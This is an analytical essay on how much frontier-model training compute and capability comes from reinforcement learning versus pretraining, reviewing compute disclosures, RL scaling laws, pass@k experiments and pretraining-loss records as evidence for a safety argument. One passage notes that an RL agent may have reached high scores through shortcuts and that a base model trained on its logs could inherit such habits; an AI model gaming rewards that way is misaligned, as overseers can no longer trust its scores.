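Spending tracks GPU-hours closely if a developer only rents GPUs, but agentic RL has other costs. A count of GPU-hours leaves out payments for tasks and the nearly 100,000 virtual processors the Qwen Team could use for its desktops. According to Kourabi and Patel, an imitation website for training costs about $20,000 and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Every hundred sites therefore add about $2 million in spending but no FLOPs.

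GPU-hours and calendar time are better guides than FLOP to the safety of training, because the concern is how long a model runs in its sandboxes and how many commands it issues there. Measuring RL in FLOP can make it look smaller when it does little arithmetic per hour, but that doesn't reduce the model's opportunity to act.

### Experiments and shared base models

All these ratios describe training runs that led to a released model, but most research compute goes to other work. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs, including pretraining and post-training. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion, so about $4.5 billion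 paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, with a plausible range from 6.4% to 23.5%. The main finding still holds for all three companies, and it weakens any safety argument based on the final run, because an experimental RL run also puts a partly trained model in a sandbox with tools, whether or not the developer releases the result. Denain and Wu don't estimate how much of the experimental compute went to RL. The share may well have been larger than in the final runs, since developers were working out how to scale a new method, but this is a guess.

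Anthropic's recent disclosures also don't show how much of its compute went to RL. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of this went to serving customers. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publicly report how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Either category could include both pretraining and RL experiments, so the percentages can't be converted into a share for RL.

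When several models share a base, RL's share of the developer's total training compute can be higher than its share for any one model. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 units of compute and then makes three products from it, with separate RL runs using 4, 40 and 100 units. RL accounts for half the compute behind the third product, but for 144 of the 244 units behind all three, or 59%, because pretraining was done only once. The combined figure better describes how the company used its processors. If OpenAI did reuse GPT-4o's base as reported, the ratio for any one of its models understates how much of the company's training had moved to RL.

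### RL output in the next model's pretraining

The training stages have also become less distinct. Kourabi and Patel report that developers save the logs of earlier RL runs and use them in later training, including mid-training, where the model still predicts text but from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. They write that OpenAI gathers data from its post-training programs for this purpose.

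As more of the training corpus comes from models trained with RL, pretraining's share of compute becomes a worse guide to how much ability comes from text that people wrote. For example, a developer might use RL to train one model to find and repair a certain kind of bug, save 100,000 of its successful episodes as text, and train the next model to predict that text, including the commands. The compute used to train the second model on these episodes would count as pretraining or mid-training, although the first model learned the ability by acting.

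Premise 1 still holds, since Byrnes's point about postdiction also applies to saved logs. But the new base model may pick up the earlier agent's habits along with its skills. If the developer kept every high-scoring episode, the agent could have used a shortcut to get the score in some of them. The developer would then have more reason to test the base checkpoint before any RL begins.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has warned that if labs agreed to limit pretraining, a developer could slip ordinary next-token prediction into its RL stage. The same computation would then count as RL.

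### Written answers and agent tasks

Most of the published figures combine RL in which the model only reasons in text with RL in which it can act by using tools. R1-Zero used no tools, so its 3.75% doesn't belong in an estimate of how much training involves acting. The figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra also mainly cover reasoning in text.

The later figures cover a mix of agent tasks and other kinds of RL. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, but the chart showing the tenfold increase plots its results on a mathematics contest. xAI trained Grok 4 to run code and search the web as well as to reason, but didn't publish how much computing power went to each. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek-V3.2's training included 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, alongside other kinds of task. Composer 1.5 is the clearest case of agentic RL, since Cursor built it as a coding agent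 and presumably spent nearly all of its RL on agent tasks. It also has one of the two highest ratios in the table, so training on mathematics can't explain all the high figures.

Agent tasks can use most of the compute even if they are a modest share of the tasks. For Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI assumed answers of about 10,000 tokens, while Xiaomi's agent episodes ran from 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. If a developer ran equal numbers of episodes at 10,000 and 120,000 tokens, the agent tasks would account for 92% of the tokens. That figure somewhat overstates their share of compute, because some of the tokens in an agent episode are command output, and reading a token takes less compute than generating one.

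Evidence from suppliers also points toward agent tasks. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies. He said that more than half of Scale's training work involved RL in February 2026, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The article describes much of that work as building environments in which models learn to carry out tasks online. But these figures are shares of one supplier's projects, and pretraining on internet text requires little from a company like Scale, so they are better evidence that RL was growing than of how compute was split between RL and pretraining.

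### Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic made the newest disclosure on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). The article gave Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and an absolute figure for training compute. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in training. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many had used far less. California and New York both use $10^{26}$ FLOP as a threshold in their laws on advanced AI.

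The figure covers RL as well as pretraining, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. RL for these models must therefore have used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is a loose limit, nearly 3,000 times the estimate above for R1-Zero.

The limit allows any split between RL and the rest of training. In a model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, RL might have used $4 \times 10^{24}$ (5%) or $6 \times 10^{25}$ (75%). Anthropic's statement is true in both cases, but premise 2 looks reasonable in the first and false in the second. RL could also have been expensive within the limit. At the price Epoch AI calculated for DeepSeek-V3, about $6 million for $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $200 million. Since processors do less arithmetic per hour in RL, the same amount of RL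 could cost two or three times as much. The spending that Amodei predicted in 2025 could therefore fit within the limit.

The statement also applies only to "most" models. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more computing power, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He had previously guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for the Opus 4 models, and had to work out how a much smaller figure might fit what he knew about their prices.

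The statement does show that the size of a company's training runs no longer tracks its total compute. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the largest training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP and expected them to grow fourfold each year. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown at that rate, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Yet most of its new models stayed under $10^{26}$ FLOP, which other developers had passed before 2026. Kaplan's explanation, as 机器之心 reported it, is that better algorithms now contribute more to capability than larger runs do, while experiments, synthetic data and RL still use enormous amounts of compute.

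Synthetic data complicates even a single model's compute total. Nesov suspects that one of the 2026 Opus models learned partly from the output of the larger Mythos. If he is right, the compute used to train Mythos, including its RL, helped produce that Opus model but would not normally count toward the Opus model's $10^{26}$.

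## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

The compute figures don't show how much of a model's ability comes from RL, which is the other half of premise 2. Some experiments add RL compute and measure how fast scores rise. Others give the base model many attempts at each problem to test whether it could already solve what the RL-trained model solves.

### The returns to more RL compute

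Since about 2020, developers have been able to forecast the results of large pretraining runs from small ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a similar method for RL after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At regular intervals the researchers tested it on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and they fitted the average pass rate to a curve that rises and then levels off:

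$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between $R_0$ and $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

A hypothetical model with a starting pass rate of 0.30, a ceiling of 0.61 and a $B$ of 2 would reach 0.455 at $C_{\text{mid}}$. Twice that compute would achieve 80% of the possible gain, for a pass rate of 0.548, and four times would achieve 94%, for 0.592. Increasing compute from four to ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ would add only another 1.5 percentage points.

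The main result was that the curve can predict scores later in training. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and extrapolated to 100,000. When the run continued, its scores fell close to the extrapolated curve. DeepSeek had also used 100,000 GPU-hours, on slower chips, for all of R1-Zero's RL.

Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, give or take 0.02 between repeated runs. This number applies to one model, one set of problems and one way of training. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. So when a curve flattens, the developer is near the limit of a particular setup and can start a new curve by changing the tasks or the model.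 The experiments covered mathematics and some programming, and left RL on agent tasks to future work.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

Khatri and colleagues kept the base model fixed, so their curve can't show how pretraining affects the returns to RL. Measuring this requires pretraining many models and running RL on each, which is far too expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did it with chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

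The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. They first learned to predict the moves in human chess games from Lichess, then learned by imitation to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. In the RL stage they solved puzzles. After each correct move, the environment played the opponent's reply, and the model got a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. This makes a puzzle a little like an agent task, in which one mistake can ruin the attempt.

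From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, Shen and colleagues fitted a joint scaling law:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $L_{\text{pt}}$ its pretraining loss. The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, set at $10^{20}$ FLOP. At that amount, models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher (the rank correlation was −0.99). The second term is the effect of using more or less RL compute than $C_{\text{ref}}$. Each tenfold increase adds $g$ to the score, and $g$ was larger for models pretrained on more tokens.

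Under this law, better pretraining therefore gives RL a better starting point and also makes each unit of RL compute more productive. Premise 2 is a claim about what fraction of the final ability comes from pretraining, but that fraction is hard to determine because part of the gain during RL depends on how good the pretraining was.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL depended on the size of the budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% of total compute on small budgets to 32% on large ones. Shen and colleagues then used the fitted law to search over model sizes as well, and the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. On a small budget, extra compute is better spent on pretraining because RL improves a weak model only a little. On larger budgets, the returns to pretraining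 diminish, so the best share for RL is higher.

A 28% share of the total means RL uses about 39% as much compute as pretraining, well above the "more than 10%" that DeepSeek reported for all of V3.2's post-training. If the trend held for large models, developers would have had good reason to shift compute toward RL as their budgets grew. But the largest budget in the search was $10^{21}$ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the $10^{26}$ that Anthropic gave as a limit for most of its 2026 models. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a 1-billion-parameter language model and math problems. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster, but this test did not establish the best share of compute for RL.

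### New environments and repeated attempts

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice on agent tasks, using equal numbers of tokens and FLOP but dividing the training material differently among environments, tasks and repeated attempts. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points as a result.

They varied one of these at a time and fitted

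$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate, $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and $L_\infty$ is the part that more of the same can't remove. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts at the same task. Doubling the number of environments thus removed about 25% of the removable loss ($2^{-0.41} \approx 0.75$), compared with 16% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain that they tested, and they claim only the order, since the exact exponents varied.

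The gain came mostly from environments that were new in substance. The exponent was 0.44 for an unfamiliar code repository, application or website, compared with 0.07 for a new problem in a repository the model already knew. When there were few environments, adding tasks hardly helped. The resulting recipe needed up to 1.7 times less compute than the common practice of running more attempts.

This is one reason RL compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and it may explain OpenAI's purchase of hundreds of imitation websites, which Kourabi and Patel reported. It also gives developers who want better agents a reason to let them operate many different systems during training. He and colleagues used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so they couldn't test whether a much larger model, whose pretraining covered more kinds of software, needs the same variety.

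### Ord's estimate of 10,000 to 100

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford is much more pessimistic about the returns to RL compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compared it with inference compute, which a model uses to answer a question and uses more of when it reasons for longer. He estimated that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

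He got this from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Both scores rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the RL line was about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. The later chart for o3 fits this pattern, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

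The figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain requires about a 4,000-fold increase (3.6 factors of ten). The o3 chart implies about 7,000-fold.

Ord also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two older studies suggested that 1,000 times more inference has the same effect as 100 times more training. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching that step would take a million times more RL compute. The estimate is sensitive to errors in this ratio because the ratio is an exponent. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the estimate would fall to about 30,000 times.

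Ord argued that developers had still benefited from RL because they started with so little of it that a tenfold increase hardly raised the total cost of training. He thought this advantage was running out as the cost of RL approached that of pretraining. In November 2025, he expected perhaps "another jump or two in reasoning ability" before scaling RL stopped being cheap.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data were too limited for a firm conclusion, because Ord had estimated slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the absolute numbers. Epoch AI also noted that performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri and colleagues' recipe as with the older GRPO method on comparable tests, although at a much smaller scale. By Ord's own method, doubling the RL slope would reduce his figure of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also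 had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the cost.

The reply is persuasive about Ord's estimate, which describes OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025 on one kind of mathematics problem and shouldn't be treated as a general law of RL. His point about cost is stronger, because RL can no longer be scaled up cheaply once it makes up a large part of the total training cost. Even if returns are poor, a developer may still want the added ability, and will then have to run far more episodes to get it.

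### Longer reasoning and better reasoning

RL can raise a model's score by making it reason better in the same number of tokens, or by teaching it to use many more tokens well. In an earlier analysis, Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the newer model gained 34 percentage points. Ord attributed 6 of these to better answers at the same length and 28, or 82%, to reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a set of graduate-level science questions and 92% on practice problems for the AIME.

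Ord had to assume that the newer model was built from the older one, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Two researchers at Epoch AI had tested Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode switched off and divided the gain about equally between RL and longer answers. Even then, the model's answers were about twice as long as its predecessor's, so their estimate of RL's share includes some of the benefit of length.

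The split matters a great deal for the cost of running a model but less for what RL adds, because a model that can't use 30 times more tokens productively doesn't benefit from having them. Ord himself credits RL with unlocking the longer chains of thought. In agentic RL, the developer pays for long episodes during training anyway, so the model has any abilities that depend on length while its weights are still changing.

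### How little information a score contains

Ord's other argument, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is about how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. An arbitrary token out of about 100,000 carries about 16 bits of information, but a well-trained model can already guess most of it from the context, so Ord put the new information at around 3 bits per token for most of the run.

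In RL on a task with a pass-or-fail score, the model learns only whether the whole episode succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the score contains on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 0.14 when the model succeeds 2% of the time and 0.08 when it succeeds 99% of the time. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a typical length for the reasoning problems of early 2025 and a million for the hardest agent tasks. The model therefore gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens in the first case and less than one per million in the second.

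Xiaomi's training steps show the size of the difference. Each has 25,088 episodes and about three billion tokens. If every score were a plain pass or fail, a step would give at most 25,088 bits. Three billion tokens of pretraining text would give about nine billion, some 360,000 times as many. (Xiaomi's comparisons between attempts add something to the first figure.)

Ord himself warned against reading too much into such numbers. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, partial scores can carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a repair worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Low information per token also can't explain the flat slope in OpenAI's charts by itself, because a constant loss of efficiency shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without making it less steep. The curve does flatten if episodes become longer as training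 goes on. When their length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, 100 times as much compute produces only 10 times as many episodes.

Small amounts of information can also change a model's behavior a lot. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer and letting the model write the rest brought its performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart. By Ord's count, two arbitrary tokens contain about 32 bits.

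Ord guessed that RL would produce deep skill in the areas developers train on and less of the breadth that pretraining gave. That seems reasonable, but it isn't very reassuring if those areas include programming and cybersecurity.

### Many attempts with the base model

The two-token experiment suggests that the ability to reason was in the base model all along. Researchers usually test this idea with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

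$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% success rate per attempt fails 100 times in a row with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, so its pass@100 is about 87%. On a test with one attempt per problem, it would score only about 2%.

In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

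$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four attempts and one success, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or one half. The published figure is the average over all the problems in a test, which can hide large differences between models. For example, a base model might solve every problem 2% of the time, while an RL-trained model solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. The RL-trained model would score higher with one attempt, 54% to 2%, but lower with 100 attempts, 60% to 87%.

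Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one of their own training runs, RL raised the share of unseen competition problems solved in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1% and the RL-trained model 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

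Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that looked guessable and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. They could judge six of these problems, and the base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of them. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a random program doesn't pass a set of tests.

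Their explanation is that there are too many possible texts for a model to search at random. In RL it therefore mostly produces the kinds of attempt that the base model already favored, and the update reinforces those that work. Rare approaches that might have solved other problems become rarer. However, a model that imitated DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

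The evidence that RL failed to widen the range of solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that RL narrowed it. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three equaled or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the competition problems, and the losses relative to the base model grew mainly as training continued. In all these experiments, each attempt was a single answer that received a score. Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might still create something new through longer training or through interaction with an environment over many turns.

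### Longer training and tool use

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, compared with 450 in the run by Yue and colleagues. The training took 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the model from settling too early on a few approaches, Liu and colleagues penalized it for drifting from a reference version and periodically replaced that reference. *ProRL* reports that the trained model found strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling."

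So the result of Yue and colleagues may be partly due to short training. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and that the model eventually stopped improving or got worse. NVIDIA's next method had the model make more attempts at each problem, the kind of expansion that He and colleagues found least productive for agents.

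Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested tool use. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions such as what nationality a certain film's director is. The model must read the director's name in the first search result before it can write the second query. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches in each attempt.

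With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. With a single attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 33.5%. The RL-trained model's advantage appeared and grew as attempts increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the agent new capabilities, but the RL-trained and base models differed on too few questions to support this. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If RL had no effect and each of these six were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, the RL-trained model gained three and lost three. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't prove that a model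 can't solve it. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a $0.99^{64}$, or 53%, chance of failing all 64 attempts.

The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model trained on correct demonstrations of the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the test questions. The RL-trained model solved nine that this copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. The model evidently learned something from having its own attempts scored that it didn't learn from copying good examples.

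RL also brought little improvement at 16 attempts in the chess experiments, but there Shen and colleagues could see the probability the model assigned to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This helps explain why the gain at 16 attempts was so small, and it shows that a nearly unchanged average can hide both real discoveries and real losses.

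### What counts as a new ability

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. With enough attempts, it would eventually write any proof or program, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. So it is trivially true that RL never produces a text the base model couldn't have written. The useful question is how many attempts the base model would need, and whether that many is practical.

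A pretrained model can often solve short mathematics problems before RL if it is allowed several attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model's single most likely answer to each problem was wrong, but when its answers were sampled at random, it was right 23.5% of the time on average and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer RL could add modest improvements in reasoning beyond this.

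RL can also make only a few changes. In experiments described in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model writes a solution, but researchers substitute the RL-trained model's choice of token at a handful of uncertain points. This recovers most of the RL-trained model's accuracy. The result is good evidence that RL elicits abilities the base model already has, but the base model can't yet solve the problems reliably without those substitutions.

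The best candidates for new abilities that RL adds are those that require a model to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used tasks made of insertions and deletions. RL on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed the two. RL on mixed sequences clearly improved performance on them, and it did about as well on single operations as RL on single operations did. For mixed sequences, the model had to learn to switch between operations and carry the intermediate result forward, which training on single operations did not teach.

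*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) generalizes from results like these to argue that RL strengthens the steps a model can already do until the model is likely to complete chains of steps that were practically out of reach before. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) agrees that reweighting complete solutions can't account for all the gains. It also describes experiments in which RL mostly made the model carry out familiar plans more reliably, while the model still failed on unfamiliar problems because it planned poorly.

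Reviews of the field differ in emphasis. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) calls the limits of the base model "largely unbreached". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds that RL makes the base model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds fairly often, and may produce new behavior on harder tasks near the edge of its competence. This view fits the chess results and the experiments on combined skills, and Yue and colleagues could still be right about most of the problems they tested.

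### Why reliability matters more in long tasks

Most of these problems take a model one answer or a few moves. Agent tasks can take dozens or hundreds of actions, and there the difference between eliciting an ability and creating one becomes much smaller. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $q$, and any failure ruins the attempt, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$:

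| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% makes an agent that usually fails a 50-step task usually succeed. On a 200-step task, the 95% agent would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 1,000 attempts, while the 99% agent would succeed about once in every seven or eight. In practice, the second agent has an ability that the first lacks, even though the first could already do each step.

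The same arithmetic suggests how RL can go beyond what the base model could achieve by repeated sampling. The update needs at least one success in a group of attempts. If an agent is 95% reliable at each step, 16 attempts at a 200-step task have about a 0.06% chance of including a success, so training on that task would be almost useless. At 50 steps the chance is 72%, and the agent can learn. If this training raises its per-step reliability to 99%, a group of 16 attempts at the 200-step task will contain a success 90% of the time. Each stage only reinforces things the current model sometimes does, but the final model regularly does things the base model would almost never have done.

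The formula overstates the effect of errors in real tasks. An agent that breaks a program can read the error message and repair it, and its mistakes may cluster in a few difficult places. But learning to recover from errors has the same effect as learning to avoid them. An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps and repairs four-fifths of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 99% per step. RL with a score at the end of a long episode rewards both skills.

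Epoch AI makes a similar claim about real models. It agrees with Ord that RL gains depend heavily on longer outputs, but says that RL has also enabled models to do some tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute, including many of those METR uses to measure how long a task an agent can complete. Released models differ in more than their RL, so Epoch's judgment alone can't establish that RL made these tasks possible.

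### From small experiments to frontier agents

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from models and tasks much smaller than those at frontier labs. The chess models had at most a billion parameters. Zhai and colleagues used a single 7-billion-parameter model and 200 training questions, each with ten paragraphs to search. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found reliable laws over a hundredfold range of compute, but in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Smooth curves are easier to find in games with a fixed set of moves and an exact score, so these results are a poor guide to how quickly an agent will learn to manage a company's servers.

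Model size could affect how much RL adds in either direction. A large base model has learned more, so RL has more to elicit and may have less to add on short problems. It can also occasionally succeed at longer tasks where a small model would always fail, which gives RL successes to reinforce. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining improved faster under RL, but in chess the larger models showed almost no gain from RL when given 16 attempts.

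Mathematics is also unusual because the question contains everything the model needs, and repeated sampling requires only compute. An agent on a live system can't make 100 independent attempts, because the first one may delete a file, lock an account or alert an administrator. For such tasks, the success rate on the first attempt usually matters most. RL raised that rate in every study that measured it on the tasks the model was trained for, except on Zhai and colleagues' search questions.

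Interpreting a base model's results also requires knowing where its abilities came from. If its training text included the output of earlier RL runs, its pass@k score would partly reflect abilities that an older model had gained through RL.

A better test would give a frontier base model and its RL-trained successor the same tools, the same long tasks and hundreds of attempts each. Only the developers can run this test on their closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead released a record of pretraining loss over several generations, which outsiders can compare with the capability scores of the finished models.

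## OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of pretraining loss and capability

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own loss curve and capability scores for several models whose losses barely differ. Both companies measure loss on the base model, before RL begins. If two models have the same base loss and one is much more capable, the difference probably comes from something the developer did after pretraining. The two records are therefore a rough natural experiment on premise 2, using frontier models instead of small ones.

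### Pachocki's case for pretraining

OpenAI's figures came with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large dataset. He also called the predictor a compressor, because a good predictor can be used to store text in little space. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, a compression program needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to record it.

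GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Dividing by 0.693 converts these to 1.43 and 1.31 bits per token. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76, or 1.10 bits, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

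Much of any program is easy to predict, so most of the improvement within this seemingly narrow range has to come from the harder tokens. If 70 of every 100 tokens are so obvious that they add nothing to the loss, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the probability the model typically gives the correct token rises from about 5% to 8% for the other 30.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same view, saying that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. OpenAI said something similar about InstructGPT in 2022. There is also some direct evidence that a better base model helps. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with a lower base loss reason better when they can't write out their steps. In the chess experiments, models with lower loss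 also scored higher after RL.

The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics is weaker evidence. By the time OpenAI had a model with that loss, it had also spent two years scaling up RL, and a chart of loss against date can't separate the effects of lower loss from those of RL. No one had forecast the link, either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

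### The change of pace in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. They left out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so with steady growth in compute the fall should have slowed.

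The factor of seven is approximate. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The second line is also based on less than a year of models.

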